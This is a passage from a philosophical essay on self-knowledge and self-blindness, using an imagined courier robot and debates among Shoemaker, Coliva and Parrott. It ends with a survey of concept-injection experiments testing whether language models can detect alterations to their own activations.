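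Rieger admits that an agent who obeys the weaker principle could also hold the odd belief "It's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining", which positive introspection would exclude. But some sentences that look Moorean are harmless. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that even an agent with perfect introspection can believe that at least one of two Moorean sentences is true. For instance, a woman who hears something hitting the roof may be sure that it is rain or hail but have no belief about which. She can then correctly think "either it's raining and I don't believe that it is, or it's hailing and I don't believe that it is".

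### Self-knowledge as an optional part

In the 1980s, some artificial intelligence researchers treated knowledge of one's own beliefs as something to build into a system. Moore and colleagues observed that this raises a problem that doesn't arise when a system reasons about others, and illustrated it with a Moorean sentence. *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985) set out Robert Moore's solution, autoepistemic logic, which models how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs.

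The agent starts with a set of premises, T. Its full set of beliefs, E, has to contain exactly what follows from T together with correct statements about what E contains:

E = consequences of (T + "I believe p" for every p in E + "I don't believe p" for every p not in E)

E appears on both sides because what the agent believes depends partly on what it believes about itself. Suppose T contains only the premise "If the chemist were closed today, I would believe that it was". This doesn't imply that the chemist is closed, so the agent doesn't believe that it is. It knows that it lacks this belief, and concludes that the chemist is open. If it then reads that the chemist is closed for stocktaking, it withdraws that conclusion. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, a new premise never removes an old conclusion.

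An autoepistemic agent can't consistently believe a Moorean sentence, since whatever it believes, it also believes that it believes. But this is because Robert Moore stipulated that "I believe p" is true exactly when p is in the agent's set of beliefs, and required the agent to get such statements right. He didn't argue that a rational agent must know its own mind. Nichols and Stich's monitor, which copies a belief and adds "I believe that" in front, would supply the agent's beliefs about what it believes. Beliefs about what it doesn't believe are harder to supply, because before adding "I don't believe that the chemist is closed", the machine has to check that its stored beliefs don't imply that it is.

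This kind of self-knowledge can also make a belief support itself. If the only premise is "If I believe that the shop is open, then it is open", the definition allows two sets of beliefs. In one, the agent doesn't believe that the shop is open. In the other, it believes that the shop is open, knows that it believes this, and uses the premise to infer that the shop is open, without any evidence about the shop. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that an older system by Raymond Reiter captures Moore's ideas better than Moore's own logic.

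Their work is also relevant to whether Unit 7 could make everyday guesses. Suppose its engineers want it to assume that a shop is open on a weekday unless it has information to the contrary. Denecker and colleagues argue that a rule like this is about the reasoner's own beliefs, which would make it unsuitable for a self-blind machine. But they distinguish it from the claim that most shops are open on weekdays, which is only about shops. Unit 7 can store that claim and treat it as a reason to think that a particular shop is probably open.

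The logician Raymond Smullyan graded imaginary reasoners by how much they know about themselves. A type 1 reasoner believes every truth of elementary logic and draws the obvious conclusions from what it believes, but isn't self-aware. A type 2 reasoner also knows that it draws such conclusions. Positive introspection begins at type 3, where a reasoner that believes something also believes that it believes it. A type 4 reasoner also believes that it has this ability. A type 2 reasoner, such as the idealised Unit 7, therefore knows a general law about its beliefs but may not know what any particular one is.

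The later stages have their own drawbacks. Suppose we also require that whenever an agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. Rieger points out that such an agent must believe of each of its beliefs that the belief is true. Smullyan called a reasoner like this "conceited".

Positive introspection causes more serious trouble if the agent can form sentences about themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that a standard logic of belief with closure, consistency and introspection then breaks down. Its proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about systems that can describe their own proofs, but a shorter argument gives the idea. Let s be the sentence "I don't believe s". The agent reasons:

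1. Suppose I believe s. By positive introspection, I believe that I believe s.
2. But s means that I don't believe s, so I also believe that I don't believe s.
3. I am consistent, so I can't believe both. Therefore I don't believe s.
4. That is exactly what s means, so s is true.

The agent has now proved s, so it believes s, although it has also proved that it doesn't believe s. The engineers could avoid this by restricting which sentences the agent can form, or by not letting it assume that it is consistent. The argument uses positive introspection in its first step, so it doesn't affect Unit 7 as originally designed.

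### Knowing which machine it is

A machine that couldn't tell which machine it was would work poorly as a courier. *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (Roelofs, 2017) discusses a well-known kind of example in which a professor's trousers are on fire. He may know that Professor So-and-so's trousers are on fire, but this won't make him take them off unless he also knows that he is Professor So-and-so.

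*The First-Person Pronoun (1)* (2026), a chapter of the book *Selves in Doubt*, calls the inability to form first-person thoughts "I-blindness" and distinguishes it from Shoemaker's self-blindness. It argues that people need the kind of beliefs they express with "I" to plan and act at a normal human level. An I-blind subject would also lack awareness of its own mental states.

Unit 7 is self-blind but not I-blind. Its engineers link the name "Unit 7" to the planner, so when it stores "Unit 7's battery is overheating", it switches off its own battery. It can also think "I am in Mill Street and I have two parcels left". These thoughts are about Unit 7's situation, not its beliefs, so the chapter's argument gives no reason to think that Unit 7 can't plan.

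Roelofs doubts that rational agents need even the concept "I". He imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, whose brain implants connect them so closely that they think only in terms of "we". Each can move the other's body as directly as their own. When Bettie concludes that they don't need bread, Alfie's better judgement overrides hers at once, and whichever body is closer to the shop goes to buy some.

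For this to work, the two minds must automatically share their evidence and be able to change each other's beliefs without first deciding how. They also need a relationship so close that neither has special reasons to put its own interests first. Roelofs thinks two artificial intelligences might reach this state without having thought of themselves as individuals. They could each promise to honour commitments the other makes on their behalf, before either knows which of the two it is. Roelofs isn't sure such promises would be valid, but suggests that partly valid ones could build up to a full commitment.

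Burge argues that we need "I" to understand our own reasoning, because it marks the beliefs we can drop as soon as we see that they are unfounded. Roelofs replies that "we" would do the same for Alfie and Bettie, since each can correct the other directly.

Roelofs's answer is about a different kind of self-knowledge. Alfie and Bettie can know what they believe without knowing which of them they are, whereas Unit 7 knows which machine it is but can learn what it believes only from its log. So even if Roelofs is right, he doesn't show that an agent could do without second-order beliefs. Unit 7 can correct its beliefs by having its inference engine remove a badly supported sentence directly, but it can't think of this as correcting a belief of its own unless the change shows up in the log. Burge would deny that such correction is critical reasoning.

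### Working with people who know their own minds

Shoemaker argued that partners should tell each other what they believe so that they can predict each other's actions and correct each other's mistakes. Unit 7 can help Anna do both without mentioning its beliefs. Its planner stores a forecast of Unit 7's movements, so it can tell Anna that it will reach the chemist by half past five. If it adds that the chemist closes at six and this is wrong, she can correct it.

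The philosopher Charles Siewert similarly thought that intelligent animals might cooperate perfectly well by showing what they believe and want, without having any thoughts about their own minds. But he didn't think they could justify their actions to each other. Winokur's *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* discusses Siewert's argument and several related ones.

If Anna asks why the parcels are covered, Unit 7 can usually answer that it is raining. If it covered them by mistake on a dry day, the right answer is "I thought it was raining", and Unit 7 has to get this from its log. That may not be a great handicap, because people also rely on memory to explain past mistakes, and a log may be more accurate.

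Winokur adds an argument that applies even to conversations about neutral subjects such as climate change. Maya believes that climate change is a threat to civilisation, and she wants to convince Roman, who disagrees. Suppose Maya is no better placed than Roman to say what she believes. He could then persuade her that she already agrees with him, and she would see no reason to argue with him or anyone else who shares his opinion. Winokur calls her Roman's "epistemic hostage". Even if Roman were honest, they might spend so long discussing what Maya believes that they never discussed climate change.

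Maya may have better evidence about herself than Roman has, such as her memories and feelings, but Winokur argues that she may not have it in every case, or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Unit 7 has even less of an advantage, since its engineers can read everything in its log. If someone forged the log, Unit 7 might say that it didn't believe rain was coming.

But Unit 7 can still argue with people who are wrong. Winokur assumes that Maya starts a discussion because she notices that Roman's belief differs from hers, whereas Unit 7 can notice that his belief differs from the facts. It rang Anna because she thought the chemist was still open when it had closed, and a forged log about Unit 7's own opinion wouldn't have affected that reasoning. Winokur's argument therefore shows that privileged access makes it easier to reason with others, but a machine designed like this would lose less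 without it than Maya would.

The machine's reports about itself could still mislead anyone who relied on them. An engineer would do better to ask the machine whether it will rain than whether it believes it will rain, because it might answer the second question from the forged log while its planner continued to prepare for rain.

### Would it stay self-blind?

By definition, Unit 7 must have the concept of belief to be self-blind. Winokur quotes a case from Annalisa Coliva in which a woman can judge that something is true, defend it and take it back, but can't answer the question "Do you believe it?" Coliva takes this to mean that the woman lacks the concept. Unit 7 has it, because it can explain and predict Anna's actions by what she believes. It also applies the concept to itself, though it may reach the wrong answer.

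Shoemaker could object that this is already enough for second-order belief, because on his containment view a rational machine with the concept of belief wouldn't need a stored sentence about its own beliefs. But when the cover jams, Unit 7 doesn't behave like a thinker who knows that it believes it is raining. It would even bet on a Moorean sentence about the rain. By the working definition, it lacks the second-order belief, so Shoemaker would have to say that it isn't fully rational.

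A clever machine might also get better at working out what Unit 7 believes. If Unit 7 has a reliable sensor, the machine can reason that when it is raining, Unit 7 probably believes that it is, just as engineers looking out of the window could. On subjects where Unit 7 is less reliable, the machine would often find that something was true yesterday and Unit 7 didn't act on it, for example that Mill Street was closed and Unit 7 drove into it anyway. But apart from mechanical faults, the machine would never find anything that is true now and that Unit 7 isn't ready to act on.

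Unit 7 could find the explanation in its own manual. It can compare its log only with facts in its store, which are the facts it acts on. A human engineer who understood this might suggest that it use the ascent routine described earlier and move directly from "p" to "Unit 7 believes that p".

The machine can safely adopt the routine as a one-way inference rule, but not as a set of stored sentences. If it stores "If p, then Unit 7 believes that p" for every p, closure will give it a true belief about each of its beliefs, but the stored sentences will together imply that Unit 7 believes everything that is true. They also work backwards, so if the machine came to believe, because of a forged log, that Unit 7 didn't believe Mill Street was closed, it would conclude that the street was open. The inference rule avoids these problems because it goes only from "p" to "Unit 7 believes that p", and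 the machine can apply it only to what it already believes.

If the engineers let Unit 7 add rules to its inference engine, it will probably find this one and stop being self-blind. If they don't, it can understand why the rule works and still be unable to use it. It knows that Unit 7 believes whatever is in its store and that it is raining. To conclude that Unit 7 believes it is raining, it also needs to know that "It is raining" is in the store, which it can learn only from the log.

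## Is the reasoner irrational by definition?

Unit 7 is a problem for constitutive accounts only if their defenders accept that it is rational, has beliefs and is self-blind. Denying any of these would save the claim that rational thinkers know what they believe, but the denial needs independent support. Without it, defenders would be making the claim true by definition, like someone who insists that good drivers are patient and refuses to call any impatient driver good.

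### Does the machine know its beliefs after all, or have none?

On Shoemaker's containment view, Unit 7 would already believe that it believes it is raining. Its bets suggest otherwise, but Shoemaker could say that it has contradictory beliefs about itself, as he says of people who seem to be wrong about their own minds.

This extra, second-order belief would have no effects of its own, and Shoemaker, as a functionalist, can't easily credit the machine with such a belief. He could answer that the effects of the first-order belief also count as effects of the second-order belief that contains it. But then having a second-order belief no longer explains how people can say what they believe.

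Denying that Unit 7 has beliefs at all is even harder. If a dog can believe that its dinner is coming, a machine shouldn't lose the ability to believe by gaining better logic and the concept of belief. Boyle could say that its beliefs differ in kind from ours. He claims, in a passage Roessler quotes in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, that self-awareness "transforms the nature of our cognition in general". To use this against Unit 7, he would have to name something, besides being known to the believer, that human beliefs do and the machine's stored sentences can't.

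### Two meanings of "rational"

That leaves the reply that Unit 7 isn't rational. In *Précis*, a summary of her book on self-knowledge, Coliva (2019) distinguishes a "thin" sense of "rational" from a "thick" one. People are rational in the thin sense if they revise their beliefs and goals when they meet reasons against them. Although Coliva defends a constitutive account, she agrees with Shoemaker's and Burge's critics that thin rationality doesn't require self-knowledge. Thick rationality also requires that what people say about their own minds fits how they behave. If a man often told us what he believed but systematically acted as if he didn't believe it, we would stop taking his remarks about himself seriously, and might doubt that they meant anything.

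Unit 7 is rational in the thin sense because it follows its evidence. The three-world model showed that even a perfectly logical and consistent thinker can be wrong about its own beliefs, so thin rationality doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. Thick rationality does, but only because its definition includes self-knowledge. The engineers can therefore agree that Unit 7 isn't rational in the thick sense without learning anything about the machine, which will still deliver its parcels and ring Anna when the chemist has closed.

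Critics can therefore accuse the constitutive theorist of assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. But a demanding definition isn't always arbitrary. Smithies imagines a demon that deceives someone about the whole external world. Her beliefs about rain and umbrellas are false, but she may be reasoning perfectly well. Smithies thinks that if the demon could deceive her about her own beliefs, this would count against her rationality. He adds that Nicholas Silins disagrees and thinks a rational person could be deceived about the inner world too.

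Somebody who forged Unit 7's log would be in the demon's position. Unit 7 has nothing better than the log to go by, and it doesn't seem irrational for it to trust a log that has been accurate for years. We may react differently to the woman because we assume that she has something better than a log and has ignored it.

Coliva's thick sense of rationality picks out something that matters to us, because we want to know whether we can rely on what others tell us about themselves. But she objects that Burge's account either makes an implausible claim about thin rationality or rests on an "ad hoc" notion of rationality. Someone who doubts that self-knowledge is part of rationality could also call her thick notion ad hoc.

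### What a man can learn from checking his locks

A better argument would start from something we already expect rational thinkers to do, and show that they couldn't do it without self-knowledge. Burge tried this with critical reasoning. Parrott thinks Burge overstates the importance of reflection, and starts instead from the fact that a rational person's beliefs depend on her reasons. If she decides there is no good reason to believe something, she stops believing it.

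This requirement is meant to be modest. People can meet it even if they have forgotten their reasons or never thought about them. Even a football fan's groundless conviction that the Lions will win the Super Bowl can meet it, provided he gives up that conviction when they miss the playoffs. But Parrott thinks that a rational person who ascribes a belief to herself must at least tacitly take it to rest on adequate reasons for thinking it true.

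Now suppose a man notices that he checks his locks more often than he did anywhere else he has lived, walks home very fast and keeps glancing over his shoulder. He concludes that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His habits are good evidence of what he believes, but they are no evidence of crime. For all they show, there may be no reason to think that the neighbourhood is dangerous. Parrott's argument then runs roughly as follows:

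1. A rational thinker who ascribes a belief to herself must ordinarily take it to depend only on her reasons for thinking it true.
2. Behavioural evidence that she believes p is usually no reason to think that p is true.
3. So if she ascribes a belief to herself on behavioural evidence, she leaves open that it depends on something else.
4. If she learned of all her beliefs in this way, she would always have to leave this open.
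5. So a rational thinker who can ascribe beliefs to herself must have some other way of knowing them.

One could object that the man may have excellent grounds for thinking his beliefs are generally well supported, and so can assume this one is too. Parrott replies that what matters is the immediate effect a judgement about reasons has on the belief in the first-person case, not the quality of the man's grounds. The man could decide that the streets are perfectly safe and still find himself checking the locks again that night. Parrott accepts that watching oneself may be the only way to discover a belief like this, and that it is then a responsible way to do so. But he claims that a rational person couldn't learn about all her beliefs this way.

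Unit 7 shows a gap in the argument. The machine's beliefs depend on reasons, because its inference engine removes a sentence that has lost its support, without needing to consult the log first. It can also read in its manual that Unit 7's beliefs work this way. But it can't rule out that a particular belief it has inferred from the log is an exception. According to Parrott, a rational thinker has to treat that possibility as closed. For the machine, however, the possibility is open, and it seems more rational to recognise this than to deny it. The first step therefore requires not only that a thinker's beliefs respond to reasons but also that she regard them from the inside, and that second requirement is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

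This is less of a problem for Parrott than it would be for Shoemaker, because Parrott grants at the outset that self-blindness is impossible and looks for the best explanation of why. Someone who agrees with him about George may find the explanation attractive, but it gives someone who thinks Unit 7 is rational little reason to change her mind.

### An agent that does better by ignoring its own criticism

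Another question is how immediately a judgement should change a belief. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it can't point to any mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent goes on believing its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that one isn't justified in believing it.

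Agolli then works through 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate and 100 are misleading. The agent gains a point for each conclusion it keeps that came from sound reasoning and loses a point for each one that didn't. If it gives up every conclusion, it scores 0, and if it keeps them all, it scores 100 − 900 = −800. But if the agent also has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones, it can score 95 − 45 = 50 by keeping a conclusion only when the signal is present.

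The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a different clue. It judges the reasoning correctly in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it rejects 101 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of these came from sound reasoning. Giving up all 101 would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

These numbers are invented, and Agolli says no study has yet measured such a signal. The agent also isn't self-blind, because it is wrong about how well it reasoned, not about what it concluded. But if an agent like this is possible, it responds to its evidence better when its judgements about its beliefs don't automatically control those beliefs. Parrott can allow for such cases, since he thinks rational people sometimes knowingly hold beliefs that are irrational by their own standards. The example still makes it harder to treat an immediate connection between judgement and belief as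 a mark of good reasoning in every system.

If the self-assessment could use the signal, the conflict would disappear and the agent would keep the same conclusions. The self-assessment can still be useful without the signal. In Agolli's example, the 101 disputed conclusions are worth checking further before the agent reports them, even though it is right to keep believing them in the meantime.

### Why a necessary connection would not be enough

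Suppose Parrott is right and no rational thinker could be self-blind. Shoemaker would conclude that our beliefs aren't independent of our beliefs about them, because he thinks independent things can exist apart, as trees could exist in a world where nobody could see them.

Parrott answers that two things can be independent even if one never occurs without the other. If the number seven exists necessarily, no tree can exist without it, but trees don't depend on it. The comparison with trees is also misleading because a belief is a state of a thinker, not a free-standing object. The nature of the thinker may explain why she can't have the belief without having access to it.

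A defender of the constitutive view could still reply that if a rational person's beliefs depend on what she would judge about her reasons, perhaps being disposed to make those judgements is part of having the belief. Parrott changes the neighbourhood story to show that it isn't. This time the area really is dangerous at first, but over several years the police presence increases, money comes in and crime falls. A resident notices all this and would now say "no" if asked whether the area was unsafe, but he might still keep glancing over his shoulder and fitting extra locks. Parrott thinks that he still believes the area is unsafe, although the belief has become irrational. So the disposition to judge is part of what makes a belief rational, but not part of the belief.

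He concludes that, necessarily, if a rational person has a belief, she is disposed to believe that she has it. Tiredness or distraction can stop her from forming the second-order belief on a particular occasion. The two beliefs are therefore distinct, and the connection between them comes from her being a rational thinker.

Boyle might object that this treats rationality as something added to beliefs that a non-rational creature could also have. Parrott admits that he may be committed to such a view and leaves Boyle's criticisms of it for another occasion. If the view is defensible, even a sound proof that self-blindness is impossible wouldn't support constitutive accounts over their rivals. MIT's handout on rationalism raises the possibility that a defender of inner sense could similarly claim that self-knowledge fails only when rationality does, and that nobody could be completely irrational.

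### Believing that one believes that one believes

Constitutive accounts may also require a rational person to have infinitely many beliefs. If every rational belief comes with a belief about it, the woman with the umbrella believes that it is raining, believes that she believes it, believes that she believes that she believes it, and so on. Barnett reports that Byrne and Quassim Cassam, among others, find this too demanding.

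One reply is that most of these beliefs are tacit. You probably believed that 4,017 is greater than 12 before you read this sentence, though you had never considered it, and nobody supposes that your brain kept a separate record of it. On the containment view, the higher beliefs also need no new ingredients, because whatever turns a first-order belief into a second-order one can do the same again. *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* limits the account to beliefs that a person is ready to assent to and use. Since nobody is ready to assent to a sentence with twenty "I believe that"s in it, the series presumably stops somewhere.

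Barnett rejects self-knowledge requirements, but he doesn't think the regress refutes them, because logic raises the same difficulty. If rationality requires you to believe whatever follows from what you believe, then believing that it is raining commits you to infinitely many other beliefs, such as that it is raining or Anna is at work. Some philosophers restrict the rule to conclusions that a person considers. Others accept that ideal rationality is extremely demanding. Defenders of self-knowledge requirements can respond in either way.

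Coliva, by contrast, holds that "there is just one mental state" when a person knows that she believes something. She wrote this in reply to a reader's question under *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, a blog post on her view. On her account, someone who has considered the evidence and concluded that p can express that state by saying "p" or, once she has learned the words, "I believe that p". The reader objected that people also use beliefs about their beliefs as premises in further reasoning, and that on Coliva's account each such belief would seem to need another belief about it. Coliva answered that a person who reasons in this way is reporting on her state of mind, presumably from memory, and that the constitutive account covers only the moment when she makes up her mind.

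This stops the regress, but it leaves out most uses of second-order beliefs. When George reasons from the difference between his and Anna's beliefs about the chemist, he uses a belief about himself as a premise. If that belief is a mere report, which could in principle be missing or mistaken, the constitutive account no longer explains the kind of self-knowledge that George was supposed to lack.

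### Confidence that fades too slowly to notice

The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is in it. Many constitutive theorists hold that at least some beliefs are luminous. Williamson argues that no interesting condition is luminous, and Parrott applies his argument to belief.

Suppose the woman at the window watches the clouds break up over an hour, and her confidence that it will rain again falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent in steps too small for her to notice. Suppose also, for illustration, that she believes it will rain again as long as her confidence is at least 80 per cent. At exactly 80 per cent, she has the belief and is disposed to think that she has it. A moment later her confidence is just below 80 and she no longer has the belief, but she can't detect the change, so she is still disposed to think that she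 has it. Her view of herself was true at the first moment, but it could so easily have been false that it wasn't knowledge.

This counts against the rule that rational people must know what they believe. Barnett points out that it doesn't count against the weaker rule that they must believe that they have those beliefs. If you drive through a county full of fake barns and happen to look at the only real one, you arguably don't know that it is a barn, since you could easily have been looking at a fake. But it may still be irrational not to believe that it is. The woman could be in the same position regarding her own beliefs. Parrott's view is also unaffected, because it requires only a disposition to form true second-order beliefs. He suggests that near the boundary she may be disposed both to think that she believes it will rain and to think that she is undecided.

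Williamson's argument depends on how finely a thinker can tell her own states apart, so it has less force against some machines than against people. A sentence is either in Unit 7's store or not, and a program that searched the store could determine which, with no borderline cases. The engineers left that program out, but the argument doesn't rule out adding it.

### The beliefs that people don't know they have

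Ordinary self-ignorance is a more familiar difficulty. Parrott adapts an example from Christopher Peacocke in which an academic believes that degrees from her own university are far better than others. If asked what she thought, she might consider the matter carefully and still not realise she believes this.

Shoemaker can say that the academic's belief isn't available to her, and Smithies can say that an ideal thinker would have noticed it. Others say that the link between the two beliefs holds only under certain background conditions. Parrott doubts that a link with so many conditions is necessary, and thinks it simpler to say that distraction or tiredness sometimes interferes with a normal disposition. He has a point, but he too has to explain why the academic's disposition fails even when she is alert and thinking about the question.

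Coliva has the most developed reply. In *Self-knowledge and commitments* (2009), she concluded that a constitutive account can explain knowledge of only some mental states, and in her later summary she applies it in full only to attitudes held as commitments. On her definitions, which McGlynn quotes in *Suspicious Minds* (2019), a belief held as a commitment depends on a judgement about the evidence, is within the believer's control, and is something others can hold the believer rationally responsible for. A belief that is merely a disposition doesn't come from deliberation and isn't under the believer's direct control, and the believer can learn of it only through self-interpretation.

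Coliva illustrates the difference with Jane, who tells her friends that her husband Jim is completely trustworthy. But she searches his pockets when she does the laundry and lingers over the messages on his laptop when she dusts. After a friend explains Freud's theories to her, Jane thinks, "I do believe that Jim is unfaithful to me, but he is not". This has the form of a Moorean belief, but it seems to describe her situation quite well. The first half reports a disposition and the second expresses a commitment. On Coliva's account, self-deceived people are right about their commitments, but their dispositions cause them to act otherwise.

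The restriction handles the academic, Jane and the man who checks his locks. It also gives the constitutive theorist a possible answer to Unit 7, whose beliefs might all be dispositions. But Unit 7 does assess evidence, and it gives up a belief if Anna shows it a reason to. If commitment requires only this, Unit 7 has commitments that it knows nothing about, and the restricted account is false. Coliva could say that commitment also requires a person to see herself as bound to think and act in certain ways. Unit 7 would then have no commitments, but only because the definition includes a kind of self-awareness, so the account would again be open to the charge of begging the question.

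McGlynn doubts that the stronger notion is clear enough in any case. Coliva wants to show that nobody can knowingly hold two contradictory commitments, because the two would require incompatible actions. In her example, someone who believes it is raining ought to take an umbrella. McGlynn notes that this holds only if the person wants to stay dry and has no better way to do so, so the belief alone doesn't require the action.

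### An AI that reasons well about kidneys

Real AI systems are often rational about some things and not others. Suppose a hospital tests a language model on thousands of patients who may have chronic kidney disease. The model's estimates fit the evidence, and its decisions fit its estimates. But it plans the staff rota badly and keeps breaking rules it has just read. And when a doctor asks whether it believes a particular patient has the disease, it often says it doesn't, but still recommends treatment.

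The doctor might have hoped to argue that the model is rational about kidneys, that rational thinkers know what they believe, and that she can therefore trust what it says about its beliefs. If "rational" has its thin meaning, she has good evidence for the first premise but no good reason to accept the second. If it has its thick meaning, she can accept the second premise but can't establish the first without checking the model's reports about itself, which she hoped to avoid. She also can't infer from its poor self-reports that it will make mistakes about kidneys. The rota doesn't support either argument, because failing at one task doesn't show that a system is irrational about another.

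Whether the model counts against constitutive accounts depends on why it gets its own beliefs wrong. It may be just as bad at working out what the doctors believe, in which case it may lack the concept of belief, and Shoemaker's claim doesn't apply to it. Its developers may have trained it to deny having beliefs, so that its denials don't express any view of itself. Or it may be right about the conclusions it has reached by reasoning and wrong only about habits it picked up in training, as Coliva would expect. If the doctors rule out all three explanations and the model is still persistently wrong about what it has concluded, that would be evidence against any constitutive theorist who had said beforehand, without mentioning self-knowledge, what a system has to do to count as rational. A theorist could keep the theory by raising that standard after seeing the result, but this would mean abandoning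 the original prediction.

The same ignorance can also be a fault in the model's reasoning. If the model wrote "probability of disease: 85 per cent" earlier in the conversation and now says it has no opinion about the patient, it has overlooked evidence in that conversation. This is a failure even in the thin sense, and it would still be one if a doctor had written the estimate and the model had misreported the doctor's opinion.

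But the relevant information may not always reach the process that produces the self-report. Agolli separates the information a system contains from the information it uses and the information its self-assessment can draw on, and cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which these differed. A classifier that read one model's activations scored 0.85 at telling the model's correct answers from its mistakes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored only 0.74 when the researchers asked it whether its answers were true. If the hospital's model is wrong about its beliefs for a similar reason, practice at logic is unlikely to help, and its developers would do better to train it to report what its activations already contain.

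## Models asked whether their internal states have been altered

If a model's reports about itself draw on only part of what its activations contain, researchers can investigate which part by altering the activations and asking the model whether anything has changed. The conversation stays the same, so someone who had only read it couldn't detect the alteration. George's usual method wouldn't help either. He can find out whether he believes it is raining by looking at the sky, but he can't find out that way whether a surgeon has just stimulated his brain.

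On the inner-sense account, a separate mechanism detects our mental states. Researchers should therefore be able to insert a state into a model and have the mechanism detect it. They should also be able to break the mechanism without changing the states, which would produce a model that believes and reasons as before but can no longer say what it believes. A constitutive account rules out that second result for a rational believer. On Shoemaker's version, nobody could remove a rational believer's second-order belief without also damaging the first-order belief, her rationality or her grasp of what a belief is.

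Byrne's account predicts something different. If developers altered a model overnight so that it believed Lyon was the capital of France, the ascent routine would let it report its new belief correctly, but nothing in the routine would lead it to notice the change.

### Injecting a thought about bread

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice such changes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then added this vector at one layer while the model dealt with a different prompt:

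new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer, say that it detected something, and name the right concept. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own words that a thought about bread had been injected.

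Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models when Lindsey ran the tests in 2025, performed best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Most of them detected far fewer injections than the two Opus models, and among these, the more capable models weren't consistently better. Some versions trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Models with only pre-training showed no ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

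Asking a model whether it has an injected thought is a better test than asking what it is thinking about. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what is on its mind, it may say it is thinking about love only because "love" has become a likely next word. A model that detects an injected thought should answer "yes" to the first question, and the vector for bread has no obvious connection with that word. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

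In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection affected what the model wrote, even though the model said it hadn't detected one. This looks only a little like self-blindness, because an urge to mention the ocean isn't a belief about it, and people also fail to notice why a word has come into their heads.

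In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's own turn, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 tended to call it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have relied partly on those activations, which led it to claim an intention that Lindsey had supplied.

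### Why so many models guess "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted only coherent answers, and the results varied a good deal with the layer where they injected the concept.

| | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
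|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of the time it said "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, making up about a fifth of the total. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague sense of the injected concept, a model that missed "violin" should have said something like "music" instead.

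The timing fits this explanation. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, whereas the right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it still detected injections about as often. But it mentioned the right concept much less often if they had injected into the middle or later layers. They conclude that the model detects that something is odd but not what it is, and that continued injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up details when they explain their own behaviour.

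Nichols and Stich's monitor would do much more than this, because copying a belief preserves exactly what the person believes. If a detector registers only that something is odd, a person couldn't use it to learn whether they believe it is raining or snowing.

Even the evidence for this cruder ability needs careful interpretation. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and it said yes 29 per cent of the time. In 16 per cent of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it reported that thoughts had been injected into it more often than it agreed with either of these claims, but at many layers it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection.

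The problem is worse in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say "yes" in general, including to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Asking where the injection was, instead of whether there was one, avoids this bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three small models had to pick the altered position out of ten, and all three did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

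### An injection or an obsessive prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, a model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model could pass by detecting only that something was unusual. To separate this ability from detecting the alteration itself, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up in every response.

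In one version, the model could answer only that it had or hadn't received an injected thought. The table shows how often three of the models answered that they had.

| | Nothing done | Concept injected | Obsessive prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

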